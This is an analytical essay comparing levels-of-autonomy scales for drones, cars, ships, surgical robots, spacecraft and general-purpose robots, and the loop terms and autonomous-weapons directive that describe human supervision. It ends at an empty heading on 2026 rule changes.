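Accounts of the scale differ on where it ends. Atyabi and colleagues put fully autonomous vehicles at level 9, while Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), describes the laboratory's scale as running from 0 to 10, with full autonomy at level 10.

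Whichever count is correct, the scale combines two of the ALFUS axes. The lower levels mostly concern how much the drone can do without a person, but from level 6 up, the drone must also work with other drones on a more complex mission. A drone that inspects power lines by itself, and never needs help in any weather, could not get above level 5. That ranking may suit an air force planning operations with many drones, but the power company would learn more from a score for human independence.

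Clough also distinguished autonomy from intelligence. He pointed out that bacteria are stupid but quite autonomous, while his three-year-old daughter was very smart and mostly not autonomous. In his view, a drone should be judged by how well it does its tasks without an operator overseeing it from moment to moment.

A scale can miss differences in autonomy if it measures what a system achieves and ignores who does the work. Atyabi and colleagues imagined three underwater vehicles that had to visit several points despite strong currents and obstacles. The first replanned its own route and schedule. The second found its own way between points, but an operator decided how to rearrange the visits when it fell behind. An operator controlled the third throughout. They rated the vehicles on a Draper Laboratory scale that grades a system's functions. All three got the same rating, because an operator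 with a good communication link could supply whatever the vehicle lacked. A separate score for independence from humans would have distinguished them.

### Goals and uncertainties

Antsaklis, a control engineer, defines autonomy in terms of the task and the environment. Anyone who calls a system autonomous has to specify its goals, G, and the uncertainties it faces, U. The system is autonomous relative to both if it can reach every goal in G without outside help, even when every uncertainty in U is present. U includes only uncertainties that affect the goals, and these can be in the surroundings, such as gusts of wind, or in the system, such as a cold engine.

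On this view, the word "autonomous" needs qualifying, just as an engineer who calls a design "optimal" has to say what it optimises and within what limits. Antsaklis also argues that autonomy would have little value without uncertainty, because engineers could program every action in advance.

Unlike Beer and colleagues, Antsaklis leaves sensing and planning out of the definition of autonomy and treats them as means of achieving it. This definition works well for the welding arm that repeats a taught path. The arm reaches its goal only if each car body arrives in the right place, so the set of uncertainties it can handle is tiny. Adding a camera enlarges that set and therefore raises the arm's autonomy.

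Two comparisons follow from the definition. If two systems achieve the same goals, but one can handle every uncertainty the other can and more, that system has greater autonomy. For example, an airport train and a self-driving car both transport passengers. The train runs on protected rails, and its main uncertainty is how passengers get on and off. The car also has to deal with traffic lights, pedestrians and other drivers. Similarly, if two systems handle the same uncertainties, the one that achieves more goals has greater autonomy.

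Many pairs fit neither comparison. Consider three vacuum cleaners:

| Model | Goals it achieves | Uncertainties it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clean the floor | Moved furniture, loose cables, darkness |
| B | Clean the floor, empty its own dustbin | Moved furniture |
| C | Clean the floor | Moved furniture |

Model A ranks above C because it handles more uncertainties, and B ranks above C because it achieves more goals. The definition doesn't rank A against B, because A handles more uncertainties than B but achieves fewer goals.

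Antsaklis offers a formula that can compare any two systems. It multiplies a measure of the goals by a measure of the uncertainties:

L = M(G) × M(U)

Here L is the level of autonomy. If we count the items in the table, A gets 1 × 3 = 3, B gets 2 × 1 = 2 and C gets 1 × 1 = 1. But Antsaklis intends the measure of goals to reflect their importance and complexity as well as their number. If the owner considers emptying the dustbin three times as important as cleaning the floor, B gets (1 + 3) × 1 = 4 and ranks above A. C ranks lowest under any measure that gives each extra goal or uncertainty a positive value. The formula's ranking of A and B therefore depends entirely on someone's judgement of what matters. Antsaklis acknowledges that comparison becomes more complex when the goals differ.

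A second version of the formula replaces uncertainties with M(I), a measure of the outside help the system needs:

L = M(G) ÷ M(I)

A smart thermostat that detects when people have gone out needs less help than one they have to adjust themselves, so it gets a higher level. To connect the two versions, Antsaklis assumes that M(I) × M(U) = 1, which means that a system needing less help must be able to cope with more uncertainty. This works for two thermostats in the same house but can fail when the surroundings differ. The vacuum cleaner on the tidy floor needs hardly any help because little goes wrong there. As M(I) approaches zero, the formula would give it an almost unlimited ability to cope with uncertainty, even though a toy on the floor would stop it. The measure of help therefore makes sense only if both systems face the same conditions.

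### Grading the task by the environment

If engineers cannot make a robot cope with more uncertainty, they can sometimes remove the uncertainty, as a car factory does for its welding arm. *What work can robots do?*, from the AI company Anthropic (2026), estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, but mostly in limited settings. It counts a machine as a robot only if it is autonomous and can both sense and act.

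El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) presents an estimate that grades tasks by how much control over the surroundings a robot would need. The grades run from E0, for tasks robots cannot do, to E3, for tasks they can do in unstructured places such as public roads. E1 is for tasks they can do only in surroundings built for the machine, such as an assembly line. In this estimate, 26.3% of physical tasks are at E0 and 49.8% at E1, which leaves about 24% for E2 and E3 together. About two-thirds of the tasks robots can do therefore need purpose-built surroundings.

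These grades apply to tasks, not to individual robots. The research organisation Epoch AI also assesses autonomous robots task by task, in industry, households and navigation, and judges each task by the robot that does it best. This is a good way to find out what robots can do in general, but it is less useful for judging a particular robot, since the robot that is best at folding laundry may be unable to deliver it.

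### Inferring a level from behaviour

All of these methods require knowing something about the robot's goals or the help it receives. Someone who meets an unfamiliar machine on the street or in a war may know neither. Pittman (2024) proposes estimating a level by comparing the machine's actions with a human's in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*.

The observer needs a table of human actions recorded beforehand. An entry for a car turning left might include the turn's speed, duration and angle. Sensors record what the unknown car does, and software turns both sets of actions into sequences of symbols. The software checks that both sets contain the same actions and then calculates the edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. Pittman converts the result into a minimum level on the car industry's scale, on which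 5 is full autonomy. A score below 2 means at least level 1, a score from 2 to 2.9 means at least level 2, and so on.

Suppose the recorded human driver slows down, signals and turns, while the unknown car signals, slows down and turns. Replacing the first two actions makes the sequences match, so the simple edit distance between them is 2 and the car is at level 2 or above.

The method rates a machine as more autonomous the less it behaves like a human, which seems to be a weak assumption. A self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers could match the table perfectly and get level 1, while a car with an erratic human driver could get level 4. A careful human driver who matched the table would still get level 1, because the conversion has no level 0.

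A level assigned by watching a robot is more defensible as a minimum, because the observer sees the robot respond only to the conditions at the time. Someone who watched a robot vacuum cleaner on a tidy floor, for example, could not tell how it would manage among toys.

Pittman proposes the measure on theoretical grounds, without an experiment, and notes that biased or deliberately misleading observations could distort it. It also works only for actions with a recorded human equivalent, which excludes a quadrotor flight controller's rotor adjustments.

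## Scales for cars, ships, surgical robots and general-purpose robots

The car industry's scale, to which Pittman converted his scores, has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and has been the model for many others. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) lists similar scales for drones, factories, surgical robots and telecommunications networks, then proposes its own. Because the numbering is so similar, a reader could easily assume that level 3 means roughly the same thing in every industry.

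### Cars

The scale for cars comes from J3016, a document the engineering society SAE International first issued in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), grades systems that do part or all of the "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a car in traffic. It excludes choosing the destination, so a passenger who tells a car where to go doesn't lower its level. Beer and colleagues treat goals in much the same way.

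Four variables determine the level:

- control of steering and speed
- monitoring, which means watching the road and responding to whatever happens there
- fallback, which means taking over the driving, or bringing the car to a safe stop, when the system fails or reaches its limits
- the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speed, that the designers built the system for

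Five questions about these variables, in this order, give the level:

1. Does the system steer or control speed continuously? If not, it is at level 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If not, it is at level 1.
3. Does it also do all the monitoring? If not, it is at level 2.
4. Can it handle the fallback without relying on a person? If not, it is at level 3.
5. Can it drive wherever a reasonably skilled human could? If not, it is at level 4. If so, it is at level 5.

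| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring | Fallback | Conditions | Human role while the system is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1 | One each | Human | Human | Limited | Driver, with help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited | Driver, who supervises the system |
| 3 | System | System | Human | Limited | Fallback-ready user, who takes over on request |
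| 4 | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

The variables could combine in 24 ways, with three possibilities for steering and speed and two for each of the others. J3016 has only six levels because classification stops at the first "no". SAE therefore avoids weighting one variable against another, a problem the ALFUS group never solved, but the order can look odd. For example, a level 2 system that works on almost any road ranks below a level 3 system that works only in motorway traffic jams.

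The first question also excludes some useful equipment. A car that warns of vehicles in the blind spot and brakes hard for pedestrians can still be at level 0 because, according to SAE International's 2018 edition, such interventions are momentary and leave the driver's role unchanged. The 1978 scale similarly put an airliner's collision warning at the same level as having no equipment.

### The boundary between levels 3 and 4

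The difference between levels 3 and 4 has caused the most confusion. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization revised J3016 together in 2021, and *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021) lists a clearer explanation of that difference first among the changes. The engineering news site GlobalSpec adds that the revision clarified the role of the fallback-ready user.

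Suppose a self-driving car on a motorway comes to roadworks that its system cannot handle. At level 3, the system alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they get ready. That person may read during the drive but must not sleep. They must also notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as broken suspension, even without an alert. At level 4, the system must deal with the situation without human help, for example by pulling over, and everyone in the car may be asleep.

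Some level 3 systems also stop the car if nobody responds. This does not make them level 4, because their designers still rely on a person to take over in some situations. The safety of a level 3 system therefore depends on whether its user can return to driving at short notice.

On the ten-level taxonomy of Beer and colleagues, a level 3 car resembles shared control with robot initiative (level 7), since the car prompts the driver for help when it has difficulty. A level 2 car is harder to place, but it sounds like supervisory control (level 9) because the driver watches throughout and can override the system. On that reading, the taxonomy and J3016 rank the two cars in opposite orders. J3016 puts the level 2 car lower because it counts watching the road as part of driving, so a level 2 driver still does much of the work even with their hands off the wheel.

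### A driver-assistance system and a Waymo taxi

Many new cars have a system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. It controls steering and speed, but the driver has to watch for anything it misses, so it is at level 2. If the driver switches off the automatic steering and leaves the speed control on, the system in use is at level 1. Levels apply to the system in use, so one car can operate at different levels at different times.

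The level also depends on what the designers intended. A level 2 system that goes an hour without needing a correction is still at level 2, because its designers assumed that a driver would be watching. A driver who falls asleep is misusing the system, not raising it to level 4. Likewise, a level 4 prototype with a test driver is still at level 4. An observer at the roadside could not tell these cars apart, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring a level from behaviour.

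A Waymo taxi carries passengers through city traffic with nobody in the driver's seat. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* explains why Waymo places its driving system at level 4 rather than level 5. The system does all the driving and needs no human fallback, but only within a defined set of places and conditions. It will remain at level 4 as long as any such limit is left, even if Waymo adds cities or prepares it for severe winter weather.

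Engadget gives floods as an example of these limits. In May 2026, Waymo's cars encountered flooded roads in Atlanta and San Antonio, and the company suspended or restricted some of its operations. The taxi's restricted service area is clearer evidence that it is at level 4, because a level 5 car may also stop at a flood. Under J3016, a level 5 car only has to manage what a reasonably skilled driver could, and some flooded roads are impassable for any driver.

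The step from level 4 to level 5 therefore adds no new function. On a street where both can operate, a level 4 car and a level 5 car do the same work. A slow shuttle that follows one route around a business park, with no driver and no one on call to drive, is at level 4 like the Waymo taxi, although the taxi's job is far harder.

### SAE and the word "autonomous"

Waymo describes its service as fully autonomous, but SAE advises against using the word for cars, for two reasons. First, "autonomous" originally meant in robotics that a system could make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People then began to use it for anything automated, which hides whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles. SAE prefers to call a car that needs such help "cooperative". Second, in law, autonomy means self-government, but even the most advanced car follows its programming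 and drives where its user tells it to.

The second reason is weaker against the 2014 definition of robot autonomy, which allows a person to set the goal. The first is harder to answer. Suppose an empty taxi stops behind a badly parked lorry and a worker in an office suggests a way round it. The 2021 revision added the terms remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice, and remote driving, in which a person operates it from elsewhere. The office worker is giving assistance, so the taxi stays at level 4. Under the 2014 definition, the worker has done a little of the planning, so the taxi falls slightly short of full autonomy.

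SAE does not seem to have revised the scale since April 2021, the date of the latest edition listed by a standards retailer. Researchers still debate it. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) use J3016 as a case study of how driving taxonomies have developed and what critics have said about them.

### Ships

A ship can have a crew on board while someone ashore steers it, so a scale for ships has to cover where people are as well as what they do. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began reviewing how its treaties would apply to ships that can operate with varying independence from people. It defined four degrees of autonomy for that review.

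| Degree | Who or what controls the ship | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, with automated processes and decision support | On board, ready to take control |
| Two | People at another location | On board, able to take control |
| Three | People at another location | None |
| Four | The ship's own operating system, which decides what to do | Not specified |

Degrees two and three can describe the same machine. If a control centre steers a cargo ship with three seafarers on board on Monday and none on Tuesday, the ship goes from degree two to degree three, even though it does no more of the sensing, planning or acting itself. This is a large change for the IMO because many shipping rules assume that there is a crew to keep watch, fight fires or launch a lifeboat.

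A ship at a higher degree can even be less autonomous than one at a lower degree. A ship that plots its own course and avoids other vessels for hours while its officers do other work on board is at degree one. A ship with no crew that is only teleoperated, by joystick from an office, is at degree three.

This would be a serious fault in a ranking, but the IMO described the degrees as non-hierarchical. It also noted that a ship could operate at more than one degree during one voyage. For example, the crew might take a ship out of harbour at degree one, then hand control to people ashore at degree two in open water. The degrees work well as labels for legal situations that need different rules, but using them to rank ships by capability will put some ships in the wrong order.

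### Surgical robots

In *Medical robotics*, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels for surgical robots, based on how much of the operation the surgeon controls. A scale based on who is in the room would not distinguish one surgical robot from another, because a surgeon is normally present whatever the robot does.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
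| 0. No autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Makes every stitch through the controls |
| 1. Robot assistance | Steadies the instrument or keeps it away from an artery | Controls the instrument continuously |
| 2. Task autonomy | Sews a row of stitches | Decides where the row goes, starts the robot and watches |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Works out ways to do the stitching, then does it | Chooses or approves one of them |
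| 4. High autonomy | Makes the medical decisions and operates | Supervises |
| 5. Full autonomy | Does the whole operation | Nothing |

The robot takes over more of the movement from level 0 to level 2, and more of the planning after that. At level 3, it needs the surgeon's agreement before it carries out a plan, much like a computer at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At level 4, it can make its own decisions, like a trainee doctor supervised by a senior colleague.

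Few robots on the market rank high on this scale. For *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, for surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots.

| Level | Robots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | 42 | 86% |
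| 2. Task autonomy | 4 | 8% |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | 3 | 6% |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% |

Their version of the scale started at level 1, so the count does not show how many of the 42 robots would have been at level 0 under the 2017 scheme. The 86% is also a share of robot models rather than operations. If hospitals use a few level 1 robots far more than the rest, the share of robotic operations at level 1 could be much higher.

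As with the thermostat, a high level doesn't mean a difficult job. A robot that plans and carries out a simple, repetitive procedure after a surgeon approves the plan is at level 3, while one that lets a surgeon do delicate heart surgery through tiny cuts might be at level 1.

### Spacecraft

Ground controllers can contact many satellites only at intervals, and signals take a long time to reach distant spacecraft. A spacecraft that needs approval may therefore wait hours for it. Baker and Phillips based their scale on this exchange between the spacecraft and the ground.

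| Level | What the spacecraft does | What the ground operators do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switches to a safe mode when something goes wrong | Analyse every situation and command every action |
| 1 | Reports on its own condition and surroundings | Check the reports and command every action |
| 2 | Forecasts risks and plans how to deal with them | Approve and start any action |
| 3 | Deals with faults and risks by itself, and proposes mission plans | Approve the mission plans |
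| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans, and reports the results | Check on a regular schedule |
| 5 | Also sets the aims of its missions, and reports on request | Check occasionally |

At Level 3, the spacecraft can act at once if a battery overheats, but it needs permission to photograph a storm. This split is sensible because a delay could destroy an overheating spacecraft but would only lose the photograph. A scale with a single column for planning would give both decisions the same mark.

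Level 5 also requires more of a spacecraft than of a car. The spacecraft must choose its own missions, which makes it self-directed as well as self-sufficient, whereas a level 5 car still goes where its passenger tells it to.

Clough's scale for drones put cooperation between aircraft above the levels for a single aircraft, which implies that every member of a team must first be highly autonomous alone. Baker and Phillips disagree. They point out that a simple satellite can be useful in a cluster, so they apply their six levels to the cluster as a whole. They also give ground stations a separate scale with the same six steps. A basic satellite could then be at level 0 while software on the ground plans its missions at level 4. That mission would need few staff, but the satellite couldn't act on its own whenever it lost contact.

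One part of a spacecraft can be more autonomous than the spacecraft as a whole. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) gives the example of a motor that turns a satellite's solar panels. The motor has its own control loop, which changes the panels' angle without any command when their current drops. A satellite with such a motor could still be at level 0 overall. Baker, Wojcik and Phillips see autonomy as a continuous scale and intend the numbered levels mainly for explaining satellites to lawmakers and the public.

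### Arm's proposal for robots in general

Scales for cars and surgical robots are built around each machine's one main job, but a general-purpose robot might carry boxes in the morning and wipe tables in the afternoon. In September 2026 the chip designer Arm proposed the *Robotics Capability Framework*, a scale for robots of every kind, with levels from RL0 to RL5. It is not an official standard. In *Arm brings the ecosystem together to build and define the next phase*, Henry calls it a "starting point" and hopes it will do for robotics what SAE's levels did for cars.

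Henry names only nine companies that are helping to shape the levels. More than 80 joined the wider Arm programme that includes the framework, but that figure overstates support for the levels themselves.

*Roboty dostały skalę od 0 do 5*, from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes the levels one by one and is the source of most of the table's examples.

| Level | What the robot can do | Example |
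|---|---|---|
| RL0. Reactive | Follow fixed rules in response to particular signals | An arm moves a part whenever a sensor detects one |
| RL1. Deliberative | Plan before acting, within a defined task | A robot chooses among the methods its makers prepared |
| RL2. Adaptive | Change what it does in response to feedback | A robot tries again after its grip fails |
| RL3. Contextual | Take account of the situation and the purpose of the task | A robot recognises the box in its way as one it has dropped, and picks it up |
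| RL4. Cognitive | Reason about several goals and coordinate complex work | A robot prepares a workstation for the next order |
| RL5. Self-improving | Use experience to improve its methods over time | A robot learns which grip makes odd-shaped boxes slip |

Arm's levels describe how sophisticated a robot's behaviour is, rather than how much of the work a person does. They differ most from SAE's at the lowest level. A human does all the driving at SAE level 0, but a robot at RL0 may need no help at all, like the welding arm in its fenced cell. A bomb-disposal robot that an operator steers throughout has no obvious level on Arm's scale, because the intelligent behaviour is the operator's.

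In a manifesto quoted in GamesBeat's *Robotics Capability Framework*, Arm's chief architect, Richard Grisenthwaite, complains that one company's "autonomous" robot may need continuous supervision while another's works independently within set limits. Arm proposes describing the supervision, the task and the surroundings separately from the level. It also adds a profile of the robot's abilities, including perception, movement, handling objects, learning and safety. The profile could show, for example, that a robot plans its routes very well but handles objects badly.

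The profile seems more useful than the levels, partly because the levels probably don't form a single scale. A robot arm could improve its grip over thousands of attempts, and so have the ability that defines RL5, without being able to weigh several goals, the ability that defines RL4. Sifakis avoids this problem by treating goal management and self-adaptation as separate functions without ranking them.

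Arm also has a commercial interest in the scale. It plans to link each level to technical requirements such as response time, memory and power, and it estimates that computing for robots and other physical machines could be worth $200 billion a year in the 2030s. That interest does not make the levels wrong, but a robot maker might reasonably ask whether a job needs RL4 before paying for processors that support it.

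### China's standards for humanoid robots

Other scales preceded Arm's in China. *产业碎片化催生“通用语言”需求，Arm推出机器人能力分级框架* (李, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the launch, describes Arm's proposal alongside two earlier scales and quotes an Arm executive who said the company did not want to compete with existing standards. The China Institute of Electronics published one of the two, a standard for grading the intelligence of humanoid robots, in May 2025. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center led the work, and robot makers such as Unitree took part.

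The 2025 standard has five levels, L1 to L5, and grades four functions. China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) gives their definitions, which the table compares with the sense-plan-act cycle.

| Function | What it covers | Nearest part of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and cognition | Gathering and understanding information about the robot and its surroundings, and reasoning from it | Sensing and some planning |
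| Decision-making and learning | Precise perception, logical reasoning, task planning and decisions in varied settings | Planning and some sensing |
| Execution and performance | Moving, balancing, navigating and handling objects | Acting and some planning |
| Collaboration and interaction | Communicating and working safely with people, other robots and the surroundings | None |

The first two functions overlap, since both include perception and reasoning. If a robot misjudges where a cup is and reaches for the wrong spot, an assessor could mark it down under either or both.

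Most vehicle scales have no counterpart to the fourth function, collaboration. A robot scores higher on it by working well with people, whereas SAE's scale gives higher grades to systems that need people less. A humanoid that constantly discusses its work with a nurse could do well on collaboration, but the same conversations might lower its grade on a scale of independence from people.

China's industry ministry has since issued its own standard, in force from 16 November 2026. According to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026), this standard keeps the same four functions but runs from L0 to L5, so L3 is the fourth of six levels rather than the third of five, as in the 2025 standard. The other scale in 李's report, from the robot maker AgiBot, runs from L1 to L5, like the 2025 standard. Robots at its first two levels mostly follow rules or help with particular skills, and at L3 a robot begins to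 work autonomously within a whole setting.

A separate set of six national standards takes effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements and the sixth covers testing in simulation. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) illustrates them with a robot that picks up a glass of water and takes it to someone two metres away. The robot has to see the glass and the person, plan a route, walk steadily and hand the glass over. The standards divide this work into perception, planning, motion control and handling, which is close to sense, plan and act with the last step split in two.

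These standards set minimum figures instead of levels. A robot using one arm should grasp rigid objects in at least 90% of attempts, and objects that bend or break easily in at least 85%. It should update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second. A buyer can test a robot against these figures more easily than against a word like "cognitive", but they don't specify whether someone has to stand beside the robot while it carries the glass.

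Ethics guidelines from China's science ministry, which IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* summarises, make a robot's degree of autonomy an important basis for deciding how closely people should supervise it. Under the guidelines, robots that keep learning and changing their behaviour need a dedicated supervision arrangement, with clear limits on what they may decide and points at which a person must confirm. A robot at Arm's highest level would therefore get extra human supervision, while a car at SAE's highest level needs no human driver.

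### What level 3 means on each scale

The scales differ in which features of a machine or its situation they take into account.

| Scale | Functions | Human presence | Conditions | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (SAE) | Steering, speed, monitoring and fallback | Whether someone must watch or be ready to drive | Only between levels 4 and 5 | Not graded |
| Ships (IMO) | Only at degree four, where the ship makes the decisions | Whether there is a crew, and whether control is elsewhere | Not graded | Not graded |
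| Surgical robots | Movement, planning and medical decisions | How closely the surgeon is involved | Not graded | Not graded |
| Spacecraft | Reporting, dealing with faults and planning missions | How often the ground approves or checks | Not graded | Only through better planning |
| Arm's proposal | Planning, reasoning and learning | Described separately | Described separately | Central to the scale |
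| Humanoids (China, 2025) | Perception, decisions, execution and interaction | Only as partners in the work | Part of decision-making | Part of decision-making |

As a result, people have very different jobs with different level 3 machines. The differences are clearest when the person responsible stops responding.

| Machine | What it does at level 3 | If the person stops responding |
|---|---|---|
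| Car | Drives itself and asks for help at its limits | It drives on until it needs help, and may then be in danger |
| Ship | Follows commands from another location, with no crew | It gets no new commands, and nobody on board can take over |
| Surgical robot | Proposes ways to do a task and carries out the approved one | It does not start the task |
| Spacecraft | Deals with faults and proposes mission plans | It goes on protecting itself but does not start a new plan |
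| Robot at Arm's RL3 | Takes account of the situation and the purpose of the task | The level alone gives no answer |

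## Human supervision of robots: the roles and how well people fill them

People's jobs can differ greatly between robots with the same level number, so engineers, soldiers and lawyers often describe the human's role with three other terms. With a human in the loop, the machine must wait for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts without waiting, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the machine has started.

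For example, a wheeled robot might spray weeds in a lettuce field. Its camera finds the plants, its software determines which are weeds, and its nozzle sprays them. The farmer could have any of the three roles.

| Human's role | Sense | Plan | Act | What the farmer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | H/R | H/R | R | Looks at a picture of each plant and approves or refuses the spraying |
| On the loop | H/R | R | R | Watches the video and presses a stop button if something goes wrong |
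| Out of the loop | R | R | R | Starts the robot and goes indoors |

The profiles fit only loosely, because approving and stopping are not quite sensing, planning or acting. A farmer who approves each of a thousand plants for spraying has not changed the robot's plan, but the robot could not have sprayed any of them without permission.

"In the loop" also covers a wide range of work. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it includes someone who picks the weeds from a full list of plants (level 2) and someone who can only accept or refuse the computer's choice (level 5). At level 6, the human is on the loop and has a limited time to veto the computer's choice. From level 7 up, the human is out of the loop, even if the computer reports what it did.

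### What the three terms leave out

A farmer on the loop may not have time to stop a mistake. If the camera identifies each plant 1.5 metres ahead of the nozzle and the robot drives at 1 metre per second, the farmer has 1.5 seconds to notice a lettuce wrongly marked as a weed and press the button. At a quarter of that speed, the farmer has 6 seconds, but the role is still called "on the loop".

The terms also don't specify what the person can see. A farmer can check the robot's judgement from a photograph of the plant, but not from a red dot labelled "weed", which shows only that the robot is about to spray something. A farmer who has to approve each red dot may therefore have less real influence than one who only watches but has clear video.

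The number of decisions also affects how well people supervise. A robot that handles one plant per second would need 3,600 approvals an hour, and most people would soon be tapping the screen without looking.

One job can also involve several roles. For example, the farmer might approve each spraying while the robot steers itself. *Autonomy* reports that Miller and Parasuraman made a similar point about numbered levels. They suggested applying a scale to each subtask, because a single level for a whole job is an average.

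All three terms treat the human as a check on the machine, but a person and a robot can also work as partners. The scale favoured in *Autonomy* runs from direct control to peer-to-peer collaboration, in which the person and the robot each contribute what they do best at the time. Such collaboration may be harder to achieve than full autonomy, because the robot must work alone when appropriate and also work well with a partner. For example, none of the three terms describes a farmer and a robot that weed neighbouring rows and help each other when one falls behind.

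### Three categories of weapon

The role matters most when the machine can kill someone. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, divides weapons into categories that resemble the three loop terms:

- A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
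- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows that the definition of an autonomous weapon explicitly includes operator-supervised weapons. The main legal boundary is therefore between weapons with a human in the loop and those with a human on the loop. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself is an autonomous weapon even if a sailor sits beside it, ready to stop it.

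The definition has changed very little since the first directive in 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the new version removed the word "human" before "operator". The directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change does not allow a computer to be the operator.

Some weapons are hard to describe with the loop terms even though their legal category is clear. When a sailor selects an enemy ship and launches a homing missile at it, the missile may steer itself for several minutes, and the sailor may be unable to call it back. The sailor is in the loop when choosing the target but out of it for the rest of the flight. The missile is still semi-autonomous, because a person selected the ship.

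The phrase "specific groups of targets" is ambiguous in some cases. If an operator selects four tanks at a crossroads and the weapon sets the order of attack, the operator has selected the targets. If the operator draws a box around a valley and the weapon attacks any tank it finds there, the weapon has selected them. It is harder to say when the operator selects a column of vehicles seen on a road an hour earlier. An ambulance may have joined the column by the time the weapon arrives, and it is not clear whether the operator or the weapon selected it.

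### Why the line falls at selecting and engaging targets

The directive classifies a weapon by whether it selects its own targets, not by its total autonomy. A large armed drone might take off, cross a continent, avoid storms and land without help, but it is semi-autonomous if it fires only at targets an operator selects. A gun bolted to the ground is autonomous if it picks its own targets, although it does far less on its own. The Department of Defense excludes mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles, however autonomous, from the directive.

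Excluding mines avoids a problem like the one with the thermostat. A pressure mine responds to whatever steps on it without human help, so a literal reading of the definition might make it one of the most autonomous weapons.

There are good reasons to put the boundary at this one function. Someone can often correct a drone that takes a wrong turn on its way to a target, but nobody can undo an attack on the wrong building. The law of war also requires people to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which is largely a judgement about what to attack. Finally, officials need a yes-or-no answer on whether a weapon requires special approval, and this boundary provides one. An autonomy score of 6 out of 10 would not, unless someone also chose a pass mark.

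Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Two of the three officials are the same both times. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change enough to fall outside what the officials approved. This is sensible because a weapon's performance, like a robot's autonomy rating, depends on the task and place. A gun that safely picks out missiles over open sea might do badly near an airport.

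However, not every weapon that selects its own targets needs the senior review. The Department of Defense exempts some autonomous weapons, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that they target only equipment. It also exempts weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The department's 2012 directive had a similar exemption for human-supervised weapons, but it covered only the defence of crewed bases and vehicles, and it ruled out people as targets instead of allowing only equipment.

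The exemption relies on supervision in the situations where a supervisor has the least time. For example, a ship's gun may have to fire before a missile flying at 300 metres per second comes within 3 kilometres. If the radar detects the missile at 9 kilometres, the gun must fire within 20 seconds. The system takes 5 seconds to identify the missile, so the supervisor has 15 seconds to prevent a mistake. If the radar detects the missile at 4.5 kilometres, identification takes all 5 available seconds and the supervisor has none. Limiting the exemption to materiel makes it easier to defend because the gun can do less harm when supervision fails, though materiel includes planes, which may have people in them.

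Under the directive's general standard, a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. This does not require a person to approve every attack. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where and for how long a weapon may operate, then let it operate without intervening.

The directive specifies some things that terms such as "on the loop" leave out. The controls must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and must give feedback on the system's status. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. However, these rules set no minimum time for a person to decide.

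### Software that suggests the targets

An operator can also select a target without having much part in choosing it. Suppose software searches thousands of images, proposes one building and shows the operator a single picture of it. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator approves the target. Johnson and colleagues' point about filtered options applies here, since the operator never sees the buildings the software rejected.

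*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would bring the software that suggests targets under the same rules as the missile that hits them, which seems reasonable if the software largely determines the result. But it is hard to decide what to leave out, because satellite images and weather forecasts also affect targeting. A review that covered all of them would be too broad to give the riskiest systems much attention.

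Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions. It argues that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, and that this confusion could lead to dangerous oversights when armed forces use them.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

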